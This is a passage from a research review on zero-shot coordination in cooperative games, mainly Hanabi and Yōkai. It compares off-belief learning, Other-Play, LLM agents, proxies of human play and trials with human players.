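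The experiment tested only Other-Play, in one game. Off-belief learning has apparently never been tested this way, although its implementations could diverge in more places because it has more networks and levels. Jakob Foerster also co-authored the original off-belief learning paper, the critique by Treutlein and colleagues, and both studies that used Yokai. This is another reason why a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

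### Yokai

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from one card game, Hanabi. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) argue that Hanabi has become too easy for measuring progress, because cross-play between seeds is now close to perfect. They propose Yōkai as a harder test and run Other-Play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training in it. To their knowledge, nobody had implemented off-belief learning outside Hanabi before, apart from small examples like the pet game.

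In Yokai, players share a grid of face-down cards and try to group them by colour. The full game has 16 cards in four colours, and a smaller version has nine cards in three. On each turn, a player does the following:

1. She looks at two cards in private. The others see which cards she looks at but not their colours.
2. She moves one card to a new place where it still touches the rest.
3. She either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up on a card in the grid. A card with a hint on it can no longer be moved or looked at.

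Hint cards show one or more colours. At the start of her turn, a player can also end the game instead, and the team wins if every colour forms a connected group. The score for a win is

S = 5 · (hints still face down) + 2 · (hints face up but unplaced) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints)

With four hint cards, a team that places all of them correctly earns 4 points. A team that stops with two still face down, one unplaced and one placed correctly earns 13. A team that ends early on a wrong guess loses all of its points. To score well, players must stop before they have seen every card and rely on what they can infer from their partner's moves.

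Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that all three methods still scored lower in cross-play than in self-play. With unfamiliar partners, the agents were also worse at judging when to stop, and their networks represented the hidden cards less accurately. The methods that did best in Hanabi were not the best in Yokai. These findings are discouraging, and they are the most important result so far on whether off-belief learning works beyond Hanabi.

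Yokai's rules suggest why the method might struggle there. Hanabi forbids false hints, so even a random partner's hint is informative. In Yokai, a player may place a hint on a card whose colour it doesn't show, so a random player's hints and card moves would reveal nothing about the cards. The grounded belief assumes that past moves were random, so a level-1 player learns only from cards she has looked at herself. She might still place correct hints, since each earns a point, and move cards of the same colour together. A level-2 player could learn from both habits, whereas Hanabi's rules already make hints informative at level 1.

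Yokai also poses a practical difficulty because it has between roughly 1,000 and 3,000 possible actions, many of them illegal at any given moment, while a player in two-player Hanabi has at most 20 legal moves. Random play is unlikely to sort the cards, so a belief model trained on it would have few examples of the orderly boards that good players produce. The same mismatch hurt belief models in Hanabi, and it is probably worse in Yokai.

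Other-Play has trouble with Yokai for a different reason. Listing all the symmetries of a complex game is generally infeasible, so the researchers included only the renamings of colours and the four rotations of the grid. For nine cards in three colours, that makes 6 × 4 = 24 combinations. Each run can still adopt conventions that all of these leave unchanged, such as always building a group in the same order.

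There is even less evidence from other settings. The SAMPLR method uses the idea of fictitious transitions from off-belief learning, but it trains a single learner and doesn't test coordination. There seem to be no published tests of off-belief learning with robots, vehicles or other physical systems.

### Language-model agents in Hanabi

LLM agents are a different kind of unfamiliar partner, since separate companies train them and none learned Hanabi by playing with the others. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in games with two to five players. The study first appeared in January 2026, and its leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini, date from 2025.

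Most of the games were self-play, in which separate instances of the same model filled every seat. Each model played ten games per team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed what each player could deduce about the cards. A team that lost its last life kept its points, so these scores are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who gave such a team zero.

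The study's only cross-play test used one pair of models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both from 2025. The agents had to keep track of past hints themselves, using notes from their previous turn. All-Grok 3 Mini teams averaged 14.9 points, and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. Mixed teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between these averages, and in five-player games the single Grok 3 Mini added about 1.7 points.

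Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with agents trained by self-play, whose scores collapse with new partners. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right given two models and ten games per team size. One would also expect this result from agents that use few conventions. Teams that score between 11 and 15 points, even under the lenient rule, have little to lose when a partner doesn't share their conventions, as with the k-level agents of 2021. The result doesn't show whether stronger models would remain compatible.

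Given the same prompts, Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing lives, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, then played cautiously. Such differences in risk-taking could also cause problems in mixed teams, but the researchers did not pair these two models.

Newer models have been paired with one another mainly in much smaller games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* distinguishes two ways of forming such pairs. One samples two programs from the same model, which resembles pairing two seeds. The other pairs different models, which is closer to pairing products from different companies. Programs written by five models from late 2025 scored lower in cross-play than in self-play. Among agents that choose each move as they play, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, also from late 2025, had high failure rates in seven of the nine games even when paired with their own copies.

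The study also reworded the pet game without changing its payoffs. When "light on" and "light off" became "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the barrier more often, but two smaller models that had found the grounded solution removed it less often. Translating the game into German changed their behaviour again, and Qwen3-14B bailed more. A policy that depends only on the rules would be unaffected. Rewording the instructions is therefore an easy extra test for LLM agents, and it can reveal a sensitivity to wording that cross-play with identical prompts would miss.

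The researchers report that the failures from the pet game also appear in a simplified version of Hanabi. In the full game, no published study seems to have tested models released in 2026 in cross-play, and no one appears to have paired an LLM agent with one trained by off-belief learning. Dizdarević and colleagues included an agent based on DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, among their Hanabi baselines, but they used it to study coordination with human play.

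## Testing with human players and models of human play

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use human proxies, which are agents trained on records of human games. The simplest kind is an imitation model, trained only to predict the next human move. A stronger kind starts from such a model and is trained further by playing the game, while staying close to the original model. Neither shows how people react to a partner that plays unlike anyone in the records. Most of the evidence on off-belief learning comes from proxies, with very little from tests with people.

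### Clone Bot

Hu and colleagues trained an imitation model, Clone Bot, on games from the website Board Game Arena. They then paired it with their agents in two-player Hanabi:

| Agent | Average score with Clone Bot |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play agents from 2020 | 0.83 ± 0.31 |
| Other-Play | 8.55 ± 0.48 |
| k-level reasoning | 13.03 ± 1.91 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 13.56 ± 0.15 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 16.03 ± 0.14 |
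| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 16.54 ± 0.28 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 16.76 ± 0.16 |

The researchers write that level 1 already cooperates with human-like policies better than any earlier method. It clearly beats Other-Play, by five points, but leads k-level reasoning by only half a point. The uncertainty on the k-level score is almost two points, so the data don't show which of those two is better. Level 4 has a more convincing lead over k-level reasoning, at 3.7 points. Most of the gain from adding levels comes at level 2.

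With three players, off-belief learning's best score was 14.09, at level 2. Other-Play scored 12.18, and Clone Bot scored 17.46 with copies of itself. Off-belief learning led Other-Play by about two points, compared with eight in the two-player game.

Hu and colleagues predicted that off-belief learning would probably also do much better than Other-Play with real people, but the only human-like partner in their paper was Clone Bot.

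Clone Bot is also a weak stand-in for a person. It is trained to imitate what people do in the positions they usually reach. An unusual partner soon leads it into other positions, and nothing in its training teaches it how to recover. A low score with Clone Bot may therefore reflect the bot's mistakes in positions that a person would have handled.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues built stronger proxies for a public benchmark, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a site whose players use a published collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They made four proxies from these games, two for each team size.

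Each proxy began as an imitation model with a memory of the game so far. It then practised with copies of itself, using the loss

L = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO + λ · Σₐ π_BC(a) · log[ π_BC(a) / π_HP(a) ]

where L_IPPO is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, π_BC is the imitation model, π_HP is the proxy and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The sum becomes large if the proxy almost stops making a move that people often make.

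The practice made the proxies far more reliable than the imitation models. The imitation models scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games, while each proxy scored zero in at most 0.34% of games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies had average scores of 22.55 and 22.97, and the three-player proxies had average scores of 20.88 and 21.21.

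The proxies run on the organisers' server, so nobody can train an agent against them. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. They may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games that the organisers released. An optional second task, scored by loss, is to predict human moves in unseen games.

Here are the results at launch in 2025, with medians in brackets:

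| Agent | Human data used | Two-player score | Prediction loss, two players | Three-player score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | 1.33 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitation model | Released games | 19.41 (20) | 10.82 | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 3.52 | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 (19) | 7.81 | 12.87 (18) |
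| Imitation, then regularised practice | Released games | 12.76 (15) | 0.96 | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play with IPPO | None | 10.16 (14) | 12.60 | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | Written conventions | 9.91 (0) | Not tested | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told only the game state | None | 5.43 (0) | Not tested | 14.38 (18) |
| Imitation only | Released games | 2.12 (0) | 0.86 | 3.31 (0) |
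| *For reference:* best response, all games | Full collection | 22.59 (23) | 5.00 | 18.80 (19) |
| *For reference:* the proxies themselves | Full collection | 22.76 (23) | 0.54 | 20.86 (21) |

Fictitious co-play trains one agent to play well with a population of others. The population here consists of agents from 36 self-play runs, each sampled at four stages of training. The AH2AC2 documentation links to a public leaderboard, where later entries may have changed the rankings.

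Level 4 of off-belief learning, trained without any human games, came within two points of the proxies' own score. It beat Other-Play by seven points, which is consistent with the Clone Bot results. But level 4 relies on conventions more than any other agent in the 2021 paper. The challenge did not include level 1, so it provides no evidence about grounded play itself.

The best-response agent trained on an imitation model from the 1,858 released games scored less than off-belief learning, but the one trained with the full collection scored 1.55 points more. The amount of human data needed to match off-belief learning lies somewhere between these two amounts, but the study did not test any intermediate ones. A designer who has plenty of records from the agent's future partners should probably use them.

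Playing well with people and predicting their moves were quite different skills. The imitation model predicted moves better than level 4 did but scored only 2.12. The best response scored 19.41, yet its prediction loss was much higher than the roughly 3.0 (in natural logarithms) that comes from giving 20 moves equal probability. It had learned replies that suit human partners, including some that people would rarely choose themselves.

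Some of the comparisons give off-belief learning an advantage. The best-response and IPPO agents used networks without memory, and the researchers trained fictitious co-play and IPPO only once each. The baselines also leave out the high-entropy version of IPPO, which later matched off-belief learning in cross-play. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, so its lead of 0.6 points in the three-player game could easily be due to chance.

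### How closely the proxies resemble people

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies with human players. In held-out two-player games, the proxies' most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitation models' did, and the human move was among the proxies' four most likely 95% of the time. When a hint was available, people gave one on 47% of turns, and the two-player proxies on 45% and 48%. When playing a card, the proxies also had about as much information about it as people did.

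These checks use games in which both players follow the same family of conventions, but a coordination test depends on how a person reacts when the partner doesn't follow them. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the proxies can respond to such a partner because they take the partner's earlier moves into account. But games between H-Group players include few examples of such partners. Dizdarević and colleagues leave tests of the proxies with people to future work.

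Records of human games can also underrepresent failures. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon games when a perfect score is out of reach. The released two-player games contain no score below 13 and average 23.37. A model that learns from such games has few examples of the serious misunderstandings that an unfamiliar partner is likely to cause.

Fukushima and Puphal tested whether imitation preserves individual conventions. They trained one model on 1,700 of the released human games and, as a control, another on a similar number of games played by level 5 of off-belief learning. Both models played very badly with copies of themselves, so they paired each with level 5 and measured the convention gap, the margin by which plays fail less often than the literal odds predict.

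The human clone had learned the most common convention, playing a card right after a colour hint. Its gap in the main category of such plays was +59.9 percentage points, close to level 5's +56.8. But on plays that followed a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 in human pairs. Its plays of new cards that had received no hint failed 95.5% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that imitation lost the rare conventions that distinguish people from the agents.

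The choice of partner weakens this conclusion. Level 5 seldom hints at one card to make its partner play another. Human players expect such hints, so even a perfect copy of one would have misread level 5's hints and lost lives. The control doesn't rule this out, because a clone of level 5 has no reason to expect them. A better test would pair the clone of human play with a partner that gives such hints.

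Fukushima and Puphal did not test the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from far more data and were then trained further through play. In their control series, a clone trained on 20,000 games reproduced its source much more faithfully than one trained on 1,858, so the proxies may have kept some of the rarer conventions.

### What records of human games show

Records of human pairs show how far experienced players depart from grounded play. *The Convention Gap* analysed 9,017 plays by 155 players on hanab.live. Based on the rules alone, 31.4% of the plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.3% did. This gap of +26.2 percentage points is larger than the gap for any level of off-belief learning. In the games released for AH2AC2, none of which appear in the first collection, the gap was +27.6 points.

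People did not have a larger gap because they played better. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points, and the human games averaged 18.52.

The same study also looked at the other cards in each player's hand. If players had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6% of the plays would have failed, about three times the actual rate. This shows that experienced partners put a lot of information into their choice of hint, and a grounded listener does not use that information. The 15.6% is not an estimate of a grounded player's failure rate, because a grounded player would have waited on many of those turns.

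People and the later agents are very similar on common plays. For cards played right after a colour hint, the gap was +40.9 points for people and +40.3 for level 5, although people made such plays less often.

#### Hints that point to another card

The main difference is in indirect hints, which H-Group players call finesses. Suppose all five stacks are at 1, and your partner gives you a hint that one of your cards is a 3. No 3 can be played yet, so the hint can't mean "play this card now". If you know the convention, you conclude that you must also hold the missing 2. You assume it is in an agreed position, such as the newest card in your hand, and play that card without any hint about it.

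This looks reckless to a grounded player, who can infer from the rules only that the newest card isn't a 3. Leaving aside the partner's hand, it could be any of 35 unseen cards. Only the ten 2s are playable, so the play should fail 71% of the time.

In the human records, players made 193 plays of an unhinted card right after a colour hint had touched a different one. The average literal risk was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed, or 11 in total. (The rules even guarantee that such a card is not of the named colour, since the hint would then have touched it too.)

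About 4% of people's plays were of an unhinted card right after a hint about another card. For the level 5 agent, such plays made up less than 0.5% of the total, and they failed about as often as expected from the literal information in the hints.

The lower levels of off-belief learning provide little basis for this convention at later levels. A listener will play card B after a hint about card A only if players at the level below already hint at A more often when B is playable. Random players hint at A no more often when B is playable, and level-1 players usually hint at the playable card itself.

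However, Fukushima and Puphal's suggestion that a fixed base policy rules out such hints seems too strong for the method in general. If the base policy were a model of H-Group players, the belief model would learn from games with many finesses, and the next level could interpret them correctly. The obstacle is starting from random play. A designer could start from human play instead, but would then give up the independence from any community's habits that made the method attractive.

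#### Players who learned the same system

The human players could learn finesses from their community, which publishes and teaches them, so most of the agreement existed before the partners met. Even among near-strangers, who had played one game together and appeared in at most two games in the collection, the gap was +22.1 points, compared with +26.6 for pairs with five or more games together.

This lets players coordinate the first time they meet, but it relies on prior agreement. The records therefore cover people who had studied a shared system, and provide little evidence of how two people who learned Hanabi from the rulebook would play together.

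### People with rule-based agents

*The Convention Gap* also reanalysed 2,040 games from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents, picked at random for each game. Outer gave hints that added information its partner lacked. Intentional chose each hint to get the person to take a particular action with the card. Full did the same and also interpreted the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

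These figures cover the cards that people played:

| AI partner | Average literal risk | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points | Failure rate of the literally safest card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 22.5% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 23.0% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 35.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. Under the rule that a team scores zero if it loses its last life, teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional.

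Outer's hints ruled out the largest share of possible cards across the whole hand, but only 43.5% of the cards they touched were playable, compared with 57% to 59% for the other agents. When people responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with Full and Intentional. People seem to have read Outer's hints as instructions to play.

Two participants supplied more than half of the human plays, so the pooled figures depend heavily on them. The pattern remained when each participant counted equally. It also appeared within individuals. Of the 64 people who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional.

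For off-belief learning, this result matters more for how an agent gives hints than for how it interprets them. People may take a grounded agent's informative hints as instructions to play, as Rank Bot may have done. Level 1 differs from Outer in that it expects its partner to act on hints and tends to hint at playable cards. No one seems to have measured how often people misread its hints.

The human habit of playing unhinted cards can fail badly outside its community. Among hanab.live pairs, such plays had a literal risk of 68.5% and failed 22.3% of the time. Among people playing with the rule-based agents, the literal risk was 72.2%, and 84.3% of the plays failed. The two groups of people differ in many ways, so the partner may not explain the whole difference in failure rates.

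### Trials with people

*The Convention Gap* summarises several other experiments. Hu and colleagues (2020) found that agents trained with Other-Play scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents. Siu and colleagues (2021) found that people preferred rule-based teammates to ones trained by reinforcement learning, although the scores were similar. In a study by Liang and colleagues (2019), with 246 completed surveys, 41% of people thought an agent that hinted by implication was human, compared with 24% for an agent that chose hints by how much uncertainty they removed.

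The score therefore misses part of what makes a good partner. An agent that puzzles people may score well in a short experiment even if nobody wants to work with it. Researchers testing grounded agents should ask the human players whether they understood the agent's hints and would play with it again.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents with expert players as partners for a varied group of human testers. One agent was a best response to an imitation model, and the other, piKL3, combined learning and search with a model of human play. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. To hide the players' identities, the researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause longer over uncertain moves.

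Both agents scored higher with the testers than the experts did, so human experts' scores are a poor upper limit for play with strangers. The study notes that many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so that they can refine their strategies together after each game, and suggests that standard two-player Hanabi is not very popular among them. The comparison did not include an off-belief learning agent.

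No published study appears to have set out to test off-belief learning with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes the closest thing to a direct trial, a contest that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held in 2021. Twenty-one people played two games with each of seven agents. The winner, Cyclone, averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent the paper calls 'SAD ("off-belief")'.

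That label combines the names of two methods. SAD is the self-play algorithm behind the 2020 agents that scored 0.83 with Clone Bot. The agent's average of about 12.5 with people is closer to off-belief learning's score with Clone Bot than to 0.83, so it may well have been one of the off-belief learning levels. But a difference in scoring rules could also raise the average, and the label doesn't identify a level.

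Even if the agent did come from off-belief learning, 42 games per agent is a small sample. Scores in Eger's study had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With a similar spread, the standard error of the difference between two agents would be about 1.9 points, and Cyclone's lead would be a little over twice that. The result would suggest, but not establish, that a method built on models of human decisions can score higher than off-belief learning when playing with people.

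### Would beginners prefer a grounded partner?

H-Group players expect finesses, but beginners have no such system. Hu and colleagues suggest that people meeting for the first time can communicate by sharing simple, grounded information. They also cite experiments in which people reasoned fewer steps ahead when they expected a less experienced partner. Such behaviour would favour the lower levels of off-belief learning.

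The large gaps of expert players do not contradict this. Fukushima and Puphal point out that a taught convention can condense years of a community's reasoning into a rule that a player only has to remember. A beginner has to work out the meaning of a hint during the game, when people usually manage only a few steps of reasoning.

But players who reason shallowly about hints do not necessarily take them literally. Bard and colleagues' beginners trusted partial hints, and the people who played with Outer did much the same. The results with Clone Bot also suggest this. Clone Bot models players on Board Game Arena, a general gaming site, who are probably less uniformly trained than those on hanab.live, yet every later level did better with it than level 1 did.

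Games between different levels suggest a sensible choice for a designer who doesn't know how beginners will play. Fukushima and Puphal report these average scores:

| | With a level-1 partner | With a level-5 partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 21.09 | 19.33 |
| **Level 2** | 21.37 | 22.84 |
| **Level 5** | 19.33 | 24.16 |

Level 2 does no worse than level 1 if beginners really play like level 1, and much better if they expect more from a hint, so a designer loses nothing by choosing it in the first case. This is an argument by analogy, and a beginner may resemble none of the levels. A direct test would randomly assign beginners to play with different levels, without telling them which, and record both the scores and which player's moves lost lives.

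### Adapting to the partner

All these agents keep the same policy for every partner, but people usually don't. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game, and that off-belief learning doesn't capture this.

A single game of Hanabi can provide useful evidence about a partner. Suppose that half of all partners name a colour only when the card is playable, and that the rest name colours without regard to rank, in which case the card is playable three times in ten. If the first n cards hinted by colour all turn out to have been playable, the chance that your partner follows the convention is

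1 / (1 + 0.3ⁿ)

This is 77% after one card, 92% after two and 97% after three. A single card that was not playable rules out the convention. A cautious player can collect this evidence without risk by waiting until each card is fully known before playing it. A level-1 agent interprets the tenth colour hint as it did the first, regardless of what the previous nine showed.

The inference is harder with real partners, because there are far more than two possible habits and some situations come up only once or twice in a game. Adaptation is more valuable when partners stay together. In a repeated pet game, settling on a light code after the first guess earns an average of 10(n − 1) points over n rounds, compared with 5n for removing the barrier every time, so the code earns more in total if they play at least three rounds.

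The calculation assumes that the players agree on how to learn from a mistake. If Alice means "dog" and Bob guesses "cat", either can fix the problem by changing their code, but if both change, they fail again. Two adaptive agents therefore need a rule for who adapts, and that rule can be an arbitrary convention. When an agent plays with people, researchers usually assume that the agent should adapt.

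People often learn to coordinate quickly in simple tasks. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) includes a small user study in which pairs repeatedly chose actions together. In one test, the partners in each of the first three pairs listed chose different actions on their first try but matched by the fifth. The paper divides an agent's policy into a part for the task and a part for the partner's conventions, so that the agent can keep what it has learned about a partner when the task changes. Its Hanabi experiment used a tiny version of the game, with one colour and two cards per hand, and partners trained by self-play.

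Nekoei and colleagues (2023) argued for few-shot coordination, in which an agent must improve with a new partner after limited experience. They found that existing zero-shot methods struggle to adapt, according to Dizdarević and colleagues. This is a serious limitation for methods meant mainly to cope with unfamiliar partners, because an agent that plays well in its first game with a partner may not improve in later ones.

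AH2AC2 tests a restricted form of adaptation. Entrants can learn from the released games beforehand, but their agents get no practice with the proxies, whose networks don't change. Under these conditions, agents that learned from 1,858 games did not beat level 4 of off-belief learning. In the earlier off-team learning experiments, training on Clone Bot's recorded games helped only slightly.

An adaptive agent still needs a policy for the first few moves, when it knows nothing about its partner. Grounded play or level 2 would be a reasonable choice, since neither relies on an arbitrary code and both give the agent time to observe its partner. The agent could then give more weight to the conventions its partner uses. No published trial with people seems to compare such an agent with a fixed policy from off-belief learning.
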